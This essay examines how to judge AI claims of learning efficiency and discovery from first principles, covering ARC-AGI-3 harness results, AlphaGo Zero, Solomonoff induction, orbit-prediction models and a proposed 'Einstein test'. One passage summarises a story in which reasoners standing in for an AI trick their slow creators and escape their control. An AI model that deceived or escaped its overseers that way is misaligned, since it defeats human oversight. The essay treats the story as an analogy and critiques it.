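OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize agrees that Astra surpassed people on this measure, but does not say that it is AGI, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a small part of that ability. They have fixed rules, a definite goal and no chance events, and a player can finish most of them in a few minutes. Someone learning to run a restaurant, by contrast, has to deal with suppliers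 who change their prices and customers who stop coming without saying why. The foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's result.

### The two harnesses

Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses the same weights but also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations to fit the context window.

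Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than it scored under the standard harness with the setting at maximum. Constantin also objects to a comparison that spread widely after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

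The headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no rules or strategies for the games, so it can't have supplied a way to win them. It let the model use more of its own earlier thinking. People in the testing centre could remember what they were thinking two moves earlier, so the adapter seems closer to their playing conditions. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same interface. In November, Fable 5.2 came first under the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with the provider's.

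The foundation changed its policy during the year. In April the *ARC-AGI-3* report said that official scores would not use a harness. It cited an experiment with harnesses that researchers had built around a few public games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. This is strong evidence against allowing harnesses designed for particular games, but it has little bearing on features that every customer of a model can use. In the summer OpenAI claimed that Sol could beat Opus 5 with two extra settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply, which allowed general settings available to all users but ruled out anything "custom-made to solve the benchmark". The foundation now reports both kinds of score.

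Chollet's formula does not include cost, so a judge who uses it can find that Astra learned these games more efficiently than people even though it cost over twenty times as much. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, however, plots cost beside the score on the grounds that intelligence includes using few resources. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, and its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. People cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The foundation also estimates that the electricity a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Comparing that with Astra's cost exaggerates the gap, because a model's price covers much more than electricity.

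### Training before the game

The main objection to all these results is that the score counts actions within the game and ignores the training that came before it. In terms of the formula, ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to *E* and assumes that *P* is about the same for everyone. If Astra started with much more relevant knowledge than the people did, it is in Ana's position, and the action count overstates how efficiently it learns.

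One reply is that people also start with prior knowledge. The players were adults who had spent decades handling objects and pursuing goals, and many had presumably played video games. The size of a model's training data also doesn't measure *P*, which includes only what helps with the task.

Chollet says that a test should control for knowledge about the world but not for general learning strategies, because those strategies are the intelligence the test is meant to measure. If Astra learned in training to try each control once, write down what happened and test its theory on the next level, this would count in its favour. Chollet admits that the line between knowledge and strategy is partly subjective.

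These replies fail if a developer trained a model on thousands of games made to resemble the test. To keep such training from helping, the foundation makes the private games differ from the public ones and from each other. But people can still prepare a system for the format. Entrants to the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition build their systems for it, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. A high score alone can't show whether a commercial model was prepared similarly.

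The pattern of scores gives some indirect evidence. In October the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, so skill at the grid puzzles does not automatically carry over to the games. By November, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had models above 97%. The companies might have found better ways to train general reasoning, or they might all have trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* says that the ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning. The team had seen recordings of play, so its opinion deserves weight, but these don't show what was in the training data.

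A judgment of learning efficiency depends largely on whether training counts as experience or as prior knowledge. Chollet gives the example of a program that trains neural networks to play games. In the formula, the intelligent system is the training program, and the finished network is its product. If Astra is treated this way, all of its training is experience, and the fair comparison is between an untrained network and a newborn child. The child needs far less experience, at least when it is measured in words. If the system is instead the trained model with its harness, its training is prior knowledge, and the fair comparison is with an adult, as in ARC-AGI-3. There is good support for the claim that Astra learns new games of this kind as efficiently as an adult, but the claim that AI can become capable from as little experience as a child needs different evidence.

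Some systems avoid the problem by training on almost nothing beforehand. CompressARC, which won third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, trains from scratch on each grid puzzle, using only that puzzle. It solves roughly 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers chose its structure with such puzzles in mind, so it has some prior knowledge, but its score can't come from practice on millions of puzzles. On this evidence, machines can learn some rules from a handful of examples and little else, though far fewer rules than people can.

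### Measuring the whole formula

No program can calculate *H* in general, so anyone applying the formula has to estimate *H*. The foundation already makes a rough estimate when it checks that two games are different. If a single program could solve both games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the foundation considers the games too similar.

A judge with access to a model could estimate its prior knowledge in a similar way. A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a program that solves a game. If that probability is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ before the model has seen the game, the program can be specified in about 400 bits with the model's help. If the shortest known solution is 1,000 bits long without that help, the model started with roughly 60% of the information needed, and *P* is about 0.6. This is only an estimate, because someone might find a shorter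 solution or a better way to use the model's knowledge.

Nobody can read such a probability from a person, but researchers could compare adults who have played video games all their lives with adults who have never played one. If the first group needed 30 actions for a level and the second needed 60, that would at least show how much one kind of prior knowledge helps. To run the equivalent experiment on a model, researchers would train two copies, one of them on data with everything resembling a game removed. Only a company with the full training data could do this, and it would be expensive for a leading model.

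Chollet proposed a cheaper test of generalization. Developers train a system on one game, and an independent judge then invents variants that the developers have never seen. For Dota 2, the variants might use characters the system has never played. Each variant must differ enough that the best simple strategy for the original no longer works. The judge measures how much practice the system needs to reach a fixed standard on each variant, adjusts for how much the variant differs from the original, and averages the results over many original games.

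Even with good estimates of every other term, somebody would have to choose *ω*, the value given to each task. A hospital might give most of the value to learning a new ward's routines, while a software company might give it to learning an unfamiliar codebase, and they could rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

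## Judging a claim about working things out without instruction

Dev found the rule for independent events without a book, but he could already multiply, he had some idea of chance, and the teacher had told him what kind of rule to look for. In claims about AI, "from first principles" has at least three meanings, depending on what the system is given at the start.

| What the system gets | What it has to find | Human example |
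|---|---|---|
| The rules, but no human examples | Good moves within the rules | A castaway with a chess set and a rule book |
| All earlier knowledge, but not the answer | A new result or theory | A physicist with the whole library of 1907 |
| Raw observations only | The rules themselves | A newborn who sees the world through one fixed camera |

Further down the table, the system has to supply more of the framework itself. The castaway knows which moves are legal and what counts as a win. The physicist has far more information, but some of it may be wrong, and nobody can say in advance which part. The newborn would need the idea of an object before it could ask how objects move.

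A claim that a program works things out without instruction can mean that it masters a task from given rules or that it discovers the rules itself. A judge should settle which one the claim means before looking at the evidence, because a program that masters chess from the rule book may be unable to discover anything about a world whose rules nobody has written down.

### The rules, but no human examples

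The original AlphaGo began with records of expert games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training, which repeats four steps:

1. For the current position, a neural network produces a probability *p* for every possible move and a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
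2. A search looks ahead 1,600 times. It favours moves that the network rated highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. The share of visits each move receives becomes a new probability *π*, which is usually a better guide than *p*.
3. The program picks its moves using *π* until the game ends, and the rules give the result *z*, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce the error (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

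The first term of the error is large when the network's prediction of the result was far off. If it predicted 0.8 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.8)², or 3.24. The second term, summed over moves, is large when the network gave low probability to moves the search rated highly. The third term penalizes very large weights. The improved network then guides the next search, as in the original AlphaGo.

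After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had first been trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but lost to it. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later played new variations more often. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

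AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches against leading programs.

| Game | Games of self-play | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
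| Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that the system starts with a network that "knows nothing about the game of Go". That is true of the network, but the search had the complete rules from the beginning, so it could compute exactly what position would follow any sequence of moves. No scientist can do this with nature. The designers also matched the network to the grid of the board and built in the assumption that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing important.

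These programs needed no human examples, but they needed an enormous number of games. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play 182,500. AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times as many in its three-day run, and AlphaZero played about 240 times as many in its chess training. A judge who asks only whether a system worked out good play from the rules should be very impressed, but one who uses the learning-efficiency definition should be much less impressed, because the programs needed so much experience, even though they started with little relevant knowledge.

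One can object that no professional learns Go from the rules alone. Professionals learn from teachers and books, which pass on what people learned from millions of games over thousands of years. 4.9 million games may not be many compared with the number played in the game's whole history. A castaway with a Go board would play far fewer games and would presumably never reach professional strength. We can't know how good a person would be after 4.9 million solitary games, because nobody lives long enough to play them.

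The result also doesn't carry over from one game to another. AlphaZero's training method is fairly general, but its team trained a separate, narrow network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### All earlier knowledge, but not the answer

Most human discoveries start from what other people already know. Alpöge and Claude also started from existing knowledge when they proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but Riemann had already set their goal by stating the hypothesis. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that today's language models cannot take a different step, proposing new assumptions for a science to start from.

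Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, borrows three kinds of inference from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated them with beans:

- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from the bag, so they are white.
- *Induction* goes from many cases to a rule. Every handful from the bag has been white, so probably all the beans in it are.
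- *Abduction* guesses at something that would explain a surprising result. There are white beans on the table beside a bag of white beans, so they probably came from the bag.

Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule as abduction. On this account, language models do induction when they learn patterns from text and are rapidly mastering deduction, as their formal proofs show, but they lack the kind of abduction that produces new axioms.

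The main example is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. Newton's theory of gravity faced no crisis in 1907. Its one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of two objects, the floor rises to meet both at once, as if they had fallen under gravity. Einstein concluded that accelerating through empty space is physically equivalent to being at rest under gravity.

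Eight years of work followed. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations, but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly do this work if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions, but claims it could not have supplied them itself, because Einstein drew on the physical experience of falling and a language model has only text.

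Results on the ARC grid puzzles already weaken part of this argument. Zahavy accepts that the puzzles test abduction, since a solver has to guess a hidden rule, and GPT-6.2 Astra now solves nearly all of them. Zahavy replies that the puzzles give the solver something to explain, whereas Einstein imagined his own experiment. ARC-AGI-3 narrows this difference, because the player has to decide what to try. But its designers built every game from ideas that small children have, so nobody needs a new concept to win. The scores are good evidence that models can do abduction with familiar ideas, but they don't show that models can form new concepts.

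The claim about physical experience is weaker than it looks. Galileo's rule that all bodies fall at the same rate was in physics textbooks, and a system that had never felt anything could deduce from it that an apple dropped by someone falling from a roof would stay beside them. The system would still have to decide that this result is a basic principle of nature rather than a curiosity, and sensation may have helped Einstein to do so. Zahavy quotes Einstein as saying that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but that is evidence of how one person did it and can't rule out another way.

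Prediction error is not the only reason to change a theory. Newton's physics uses two kinds of mass, one for how strongly a body resists a push and one for how strongly gravity pulls it. Experiments had found them equal to within one part in a billion, and the theory did not explain why. A system that prefers short theories would have a reason to replace the two with one. Zahavy replies that the simplicity of general relativity was visible only afterwards, and that such a system might just add Vulcan to Newton's theory. This is a serious problem for a system that accepts only changes that make its theory simpler at every step, but less so for one that can follow a complicated idea to its conclusion before judging it. Zahavy also grants that an AI might notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in electromagnetism, which could be found without new measurements.

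Zahavy has therefore described a real gap in what models had done by January 2026, but one historical case isn't enough to support the claim that they are "structurally incapable" of closing it. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before 1907 and see what it proposes.

The journalist Ian Leslie is more sympathetic. In *Einstein, Churchill, and AI* (2026), he adds that great scientists often have a conviction about how the world ought to be, such as Einstein's that it must follow a single set of rules, and that this conviction guides their search. But he says Einstein was not obviously more intelligent than colleagues such as Max Planck and Niels Bohr. Under the first-principles definition, the leap of 1907 is evidence of greater intelligence. Leslie calls it insight and uses "intelligence" for something closer to IQ, so the two descriptions of Einstein are compatible.

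### Intelligence as the creation of explanations

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its definitions. It defines intelligence as "any measure of the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge" and competence as the ability to solve problems with such knowledge.

Explanatory knowledge accounts for what we see in terms of mechanisms we don't see. It comes from guessing, then criticizing and correcting the guess, and it lets us work out what would happen if something changed. Knowing when the tide will come in is useful to a fisherman, but someone who knows that the moon causes most of the tide can also say what would happen without a moon. Thomas concludes that evolution creates knowledge without intelligence, because what it stores in DNA explains nothing. Thomas also concludes that many AI systems are highly competent but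 not very intelligent.

Competence is close to the problem-solving definition. Thomas's "intelligence" combines the other half of the argument, the creation of new knowledge, with the learning-efficiency definition's criterion of how much a system gets from what it uses. It is stricter than the first-principles definition because it also requires an explanation of why the new knowledge works. AlphaGo Zero created new knowledge when it worked out corner sequences that no professional had played, but it didn't explain why they work. Dev would pass under both definitions because he could explain his rule. If he had only noticed that multiplying gives the correct answer, he would pass under the first-principles definition but not Thomas's.

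The phrase "any measure" makes it hard to rank systems by Thomas's definition. A judge would have to decide whether general relativity is one explanation or several, and whether efficiency means explanations per observation, per hour or per unit of energy.

Thomas also argues that language models cannot go beyond a fixed set of hypotheses. Once engineers have chosen a model's architecture, its vocabulary of tokens and the length of text it can handle, training only selects one of the models those choices allow. This is mathematically correct, but the set is vast and includes models that would write out a theory nobody has thought of, provided the theory fits in the available text. Einstein wrote general relativity almost entirely in symbols that mathematicians already had. We can't tell from the fixed vocabulary whether training makes a model likely to write such a theory.

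### Raw observations only

The ideal standard for learning from observations alone is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of what the observer has seen. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, it gives shorter programs more weight. If *x* is the sequence of bits so far and *ℓ*(*q*) is the length of program *q* in bits, then

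*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)), summed over every program *q* whose output begins with *x*.

To predict the next bit, the method compares the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 and with 1. Suppose the bits so far are 0101 and only two programs fit. One alternates forever and is 4 bits long, so its weight is 1/16. The other outputs only 1s from the next bit on and is 8 bits long, so its weight is 1/256. The method gives 0 a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. A real calculation would include infinitely many programs.

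Solomonoff proved that this method makes only a limited amount of error in total. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates everything the observer will ever see. That program always fits, so *M*(*x*) can never fall below 2^(−1000). The probabilities that the method gave to each bit as it arrived, multiplied together, are at least as large as *M*(*x*). Therefore

−log₂ *p*₁ − log₂ *p*₂ − … − log₂ *p*ₙ ≤ 1,000,

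where *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first bit that actually came, and so on. Each time it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, it uses up at least 1 of the 1,000. That can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence never ends. When chance affects the observations, a similar bound holds. The expected squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones add up to at most about 0.35*K*, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities.

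No computer can run the method exactly, because no program can determine in every case whether another program will produce the required output. Trying every program up to some limit is also infeasible, because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The bound limits the number of observations a perfect reasoner would need, but not the amount of computation.

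### "That Alien Message"

In his short story "That Alien Message" (2008), Yudkowsky uses this ideal to argue that people greatly underestimate what a fast and capable reasoner could infer from little data. In the story's world, one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over six weeks the pattern carries about four million bits, which form a picture. After years of work, one leading theory is that the picture shows objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture, ten years later, supports that theory. A third forces a major correction to the physics people had guessed, and later ones look much as they expect. Eventually they learn enough about the slow-thinking senders to trick them and escape their control. The story is an analogy in which its people represent an AI and the senders represent us.

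Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, while accepting that the first few images would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, for instance, a careful reasoner could infer that it is a solid three-dimensional object. But the returns diminish quickly, and the twenty-first frame adds little to the first twenty.

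The main objection is that too many theories fit the same frames. The apple might accelerate because the Earth attracts it, because the ground exerts the same force on everything, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* agrees that three frames cannot identify our universe, and suggests that titotal may still overestimate how far they narrow the possibilities.

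Two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton, since they don't visibly move towards each other. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the attraction is

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

In ten seconds this would move each apple about 1.3 billionths of a metre. titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, but no webcam could detect either movement. A slight breeze would move the apples far more. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

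The disagreement is partly about the word "consideration". Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every theory a computer can express, so general relativity is under consideration before the first frame arrives. But the size of that weight matters. If general relativity's program is 100 bits longer than Newton's, it starts with 2^(−100) of Newton's weight, or about one part in 10³⁰. Three frames that both theories predict equally well don't change that ratio.

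A commenter on titotal's essay replied that general relativity may be at least as short as Newton's theory. Its central equation is short, and it gives Newton's law as an approximation. titotal thinks Newton's law is simpler because it needs fewer symbols and is easier to simulate. The commenter is right that ease of simulation is irrelevant here, since Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length, not its running time. But neither side can show which program is shorter without having both written for the same machine.

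titotal's spaceship also helps Yudkowsky a little. A reasoner that noticed that gravity and an accelerating camera would produce the same video would have found the equivalence that Einstein started from. It would still be a long way from his equations, and further from any reason to believe them.

The story is weak evidence about learning from raw observations because its scientists already have geometry, physics, cryptography and centuries of practice at building theories. They belong in the table's middle row, with the physicist and the library.

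### Why watching may not be enough

Even a great many observations can leave causes open. Thomas uses a standard result from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Suppose someone has watched a barometer for years and seen that the needle usually drops before a storm. The needle might bring on the storm, the coming storm might move the needle, or low air pressure might cause both. With suitable numbers, all three accounts predict the same records. Their predictions differ only if someone pushes the needle down by hand, and doing so is the quickest way to find out what happens.

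Solomonoff's bound doesn't remove this difficulty, because it guarantees good predictions only of the observations that keep arriving. A system that only watches might forecast storms very well without knowing what pushing a barometer's needle would do. AlphaGo Zero could test any move instantly because it had the rules of Go, but an AI studying a new drug has to wait to see how patients respond.

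Yudkowsky could accept this and still say that people need fewer experiments than they think. In his essay *Einstein's Speed*, he imagines another Earth where physicists first measure how gravity bends light and slows clocks, add a correction to their theory each time, and only later unify the corrections in Einstein's equations. Looking back, they insist that nobody could have reached the equations from Mercury's orbit alone. On our Earth, Einstein had the equations before anyone had measured the bending of starlight that they predict. So a person can find a correct theory before most of the evidence for it exists. But Einstein started with the results of two centuries of experiments, so his case doesn't show how few would have been enough.

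### Predicting orbits without one law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict how planets move also learns why they move that way. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes apples fall and causes tides.

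The researchers simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws. They trained a model with 109 million weights, of the same general type as a language model, to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its force predictions at the other points were poor.

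Next they trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the first model behaved as if it had a separate rule of thumb for each sample.

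The comparison was not quite even, because the first model was given only positions. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path hardly does, which could explain why the model got the size of the force wrong. It does not explain well why some formulas leave out distance, because the curve of a planet's path shows that the sun's pull weakens further out.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the format of the model's data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors during training so that the model would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

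The new model learned different things depending on how many earlier positions it was given. Its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when it had 100, and the force almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999) when it had only two. So a general-purpose model can represent something like Newton's force, at least in this easier version of the problem, where every sun has the same mass.

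Restricting the model to two positions is also a large hint. In Newton's physics, the current and previous positions are enough to work out the next, and the researchers knew this when they chose the number. Yudkowsky had accepted a similar criticism of an early program that found physical laws in data, which some readers took as support for his views. In *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a commenter pointed out that the programmers had set it to look for conserved quantities, in a situation they had chosen because that would work. Yudkowsky called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim.

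Accurate prediction would not have led the model to Newtonian mechanics without the hint, because the version that saw 100 positions and learned ellipses made the better long-range forecasts. Neither version wrote down a law. Liu and colleagues found the force inside the model because they already knew what to search for, and nobody studying an undiscovered law would know that.

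## Testing a model that knows only the past

Every leading language model has been trained on many texts about relativity, so asking one about the theory can't show whether it could have discovered it. In the Einstein test, researchers train a model only on what people knew before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described the best-known version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911. The system would pass if it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

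Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld proposed the test before Hassabis did, in *The Einstein Test* (January 2025), with special relativity as the example. An earlier paper, *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024), lists seven old discoveries for an AI to repeat, including that the Earth goes round the sun. There the system gets a particular dataset or set of software tools for each discovery, while in the Einstein test it gets everything people knew at the time.

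### Choosing the discovery and the date

Benrimoh and colleagues want to test models on discoveries that introduced new ideas and changed a great deal. They exclude lucky finds, such as penicillin, and results of exhaustive search. They also have a committee name the discovery only after the developers have fixed their system's design and training procedure. Otherwise, a developer who knew the target was general relativity could train the model on thousands of exercises in which a force turns out to be a kind of geometry.

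The cutoff date matters as much as the choice of discovery, and training data up to 1911 already contains much of the answer. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, Hermann Minkowski combined space and time into a single four-dimensional geometry in 1908, and Einstein used the equivalence in 1911 to predict that the sun bends starlight. A model trained on all this would be given the leap that Zahavy considers impossible for language models. It would still have to do the years of work that followed, which Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly manage. A test of the leap itself would need training data that ends before Einstein's 1907 paper.

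A cutoff can also be too early. The Chinese journalist 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version of Hassabis's test in which the model is given only science from before 1901 and has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers. One of those papers explains the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein relied on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902, which showed that brighter light does not make the electrons come out faster. A model with a 1901 cutoff would need to propose that experiment and request the result.

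### Keeping later knowledge out

The builders then have to collect as much text as they can from before the cutoff and none from after it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe an attempt to do this with a cutoff at the end of 1930, which they chose because American copyright has expired on works up to then. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens from English-language books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

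Later knowledge gets in when a catalogue gives the wrong date for a document, or when a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. Levine and colleagues wrote a program to find and remove documents whose wording did not belong to the period, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The larger model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which reports on a feature in *Nature*, adds that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly.

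Even a small amount of text written after the cutoff date can spoil the test. If it makes up one token in every million of a 260-billion-token corpus, that is 260,000 tokens, about the length of two or three popular books on relativity.

All the text has to be scanned from paper, and older scanning software garbles many words. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained with the same amount of computation on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI scanners are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts into the old text, so the builders have to choose between more garbled words and more leaked modern facts. They are now developing their own scanner for historical text.

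Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues taught talkie to follow instructions using examples made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. But they then used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this stage, the 7-billion-weight version answered in the style of an internet list. That style does little harm in itself, but in an Einstein test, a modern model might give higher ratings to physics answers that lean towards relativity.

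Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were, meaning how improbable they were according to talkie. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only a rough check for leaks, since an event of 1935 may be unsurprising because it resembles events of 1925.

A stricter check would pair fifty facts from after the cutoff, none of which anyone could have guessed, with fifty false versions, and have the model pick the true one in each pair. A model trained on nothing from after the cutoff should get about 25 right, and would get 40 or more by luck only about once in 84,000 tries. Some of the facts should come from physics, because the training data may include a stray article about the eclipse of 1919 even if it contains nothing about Roosevelt's presidency.

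### What the model may be told

A model needs some instruction about what to work on. Benrimoh and colleagues would ask historians of science which questions the discoverer began with, before the discoverer knew where they would lead. The instructions should not suggest that an answer exists, and the model must be allowed to give up.

These rules are easy to break by accident. For special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the AI to explain time dilation, the slower running of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905. It is a prediction of Einstein's theory, so the question gives away one of the main results. A fairer question would be why no experiment had detected the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light.

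The choice of data can also give the model a hint. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022), researchers spent decades getting programs to rediscover textbook laws from datasets they had arranged so that the patterns stood out. A physicist in 1905, by contrast, had to decide which of many untidy results mattered.

Benrimoh and colleagues also let the AI request experiments. A team separate from the developers supplies the result if people could have done the experiment at the time, but may refuse if the experiment would have cost far more than the original discovery. This rule could give a model working on general relativity an advantage over Einstein, who finished the theory without a measurement of how much the sun bends starlight. Astronomers tried to photograph the stars around an eclipsed sun in 1912 and 1914, but bad weather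 and the outbreak of war prevented it. Since the experiment was feasible, the model could request it and be given the result that starlight bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc at the sun's edge, twice what Einstein had predicted in 1911.

### Deciding what counts as success

Benrimoh and colleagues prefer discoveries in physics and mathematics because experts can check whether two theories are formally equivalent, even if the theories use different words and symbols. They suggest measuring partial success by how close the AI comes to a quantity that the new theory predicts, such as an orbit.

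Mercury's orbit shows why one number isn't enough. Its long axis slowly turns, and general relativity adds this much to the turn on each trip round the sun:

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the sun's mass and *c* the speed of light, while *a* is half the length of the orbit's long axis and *e* measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury the formula gives about 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or 43 seconds of arc over the 415 orbits in a century, which matches the anomaly astronomers already knew about. But the German schoolteacher Paul Gerber had published the same formula in 1898, based on a theory of gravity that physicists later rejected. A model could copy Gerber's formula and correctly calculate Mercury's anomaly without any concept of curved spacetime.

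Checking a theory for consistency is not enough either. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that fits special relativity but predicts that starlight does not bend. A better rule would require one set of equations to give the right results for Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight and the rates of clocks at different heights.

The judges should write down the rule for success before the run. Otherwise they may search the model's output for anything that resembles the answer they know. If a model writes 10,000 theories and a physicist finds one that looks like general relativity, the physicist has done much of the discovery by picking it out. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that new ideas are easy to find in a large enough search space, and that it is harder to judge which one is worth years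 of effort. So the model should have to submit a single theory, and the organizers should publish the number of attempts. They should also have several experts mark the result, because graders of ordinary physics benchmarks rejected many correct answers, according to The News International.

### Almost no physicist would have passed

Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and supposed that something hid its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in their direction of motion, by just enough to cancel the expected signal. Special relativity came eighteen years after the experiment. General relativity was even harder to reach. The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at its equations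 at about the same time as Einstein, but only after hearing him lecture on the subject.

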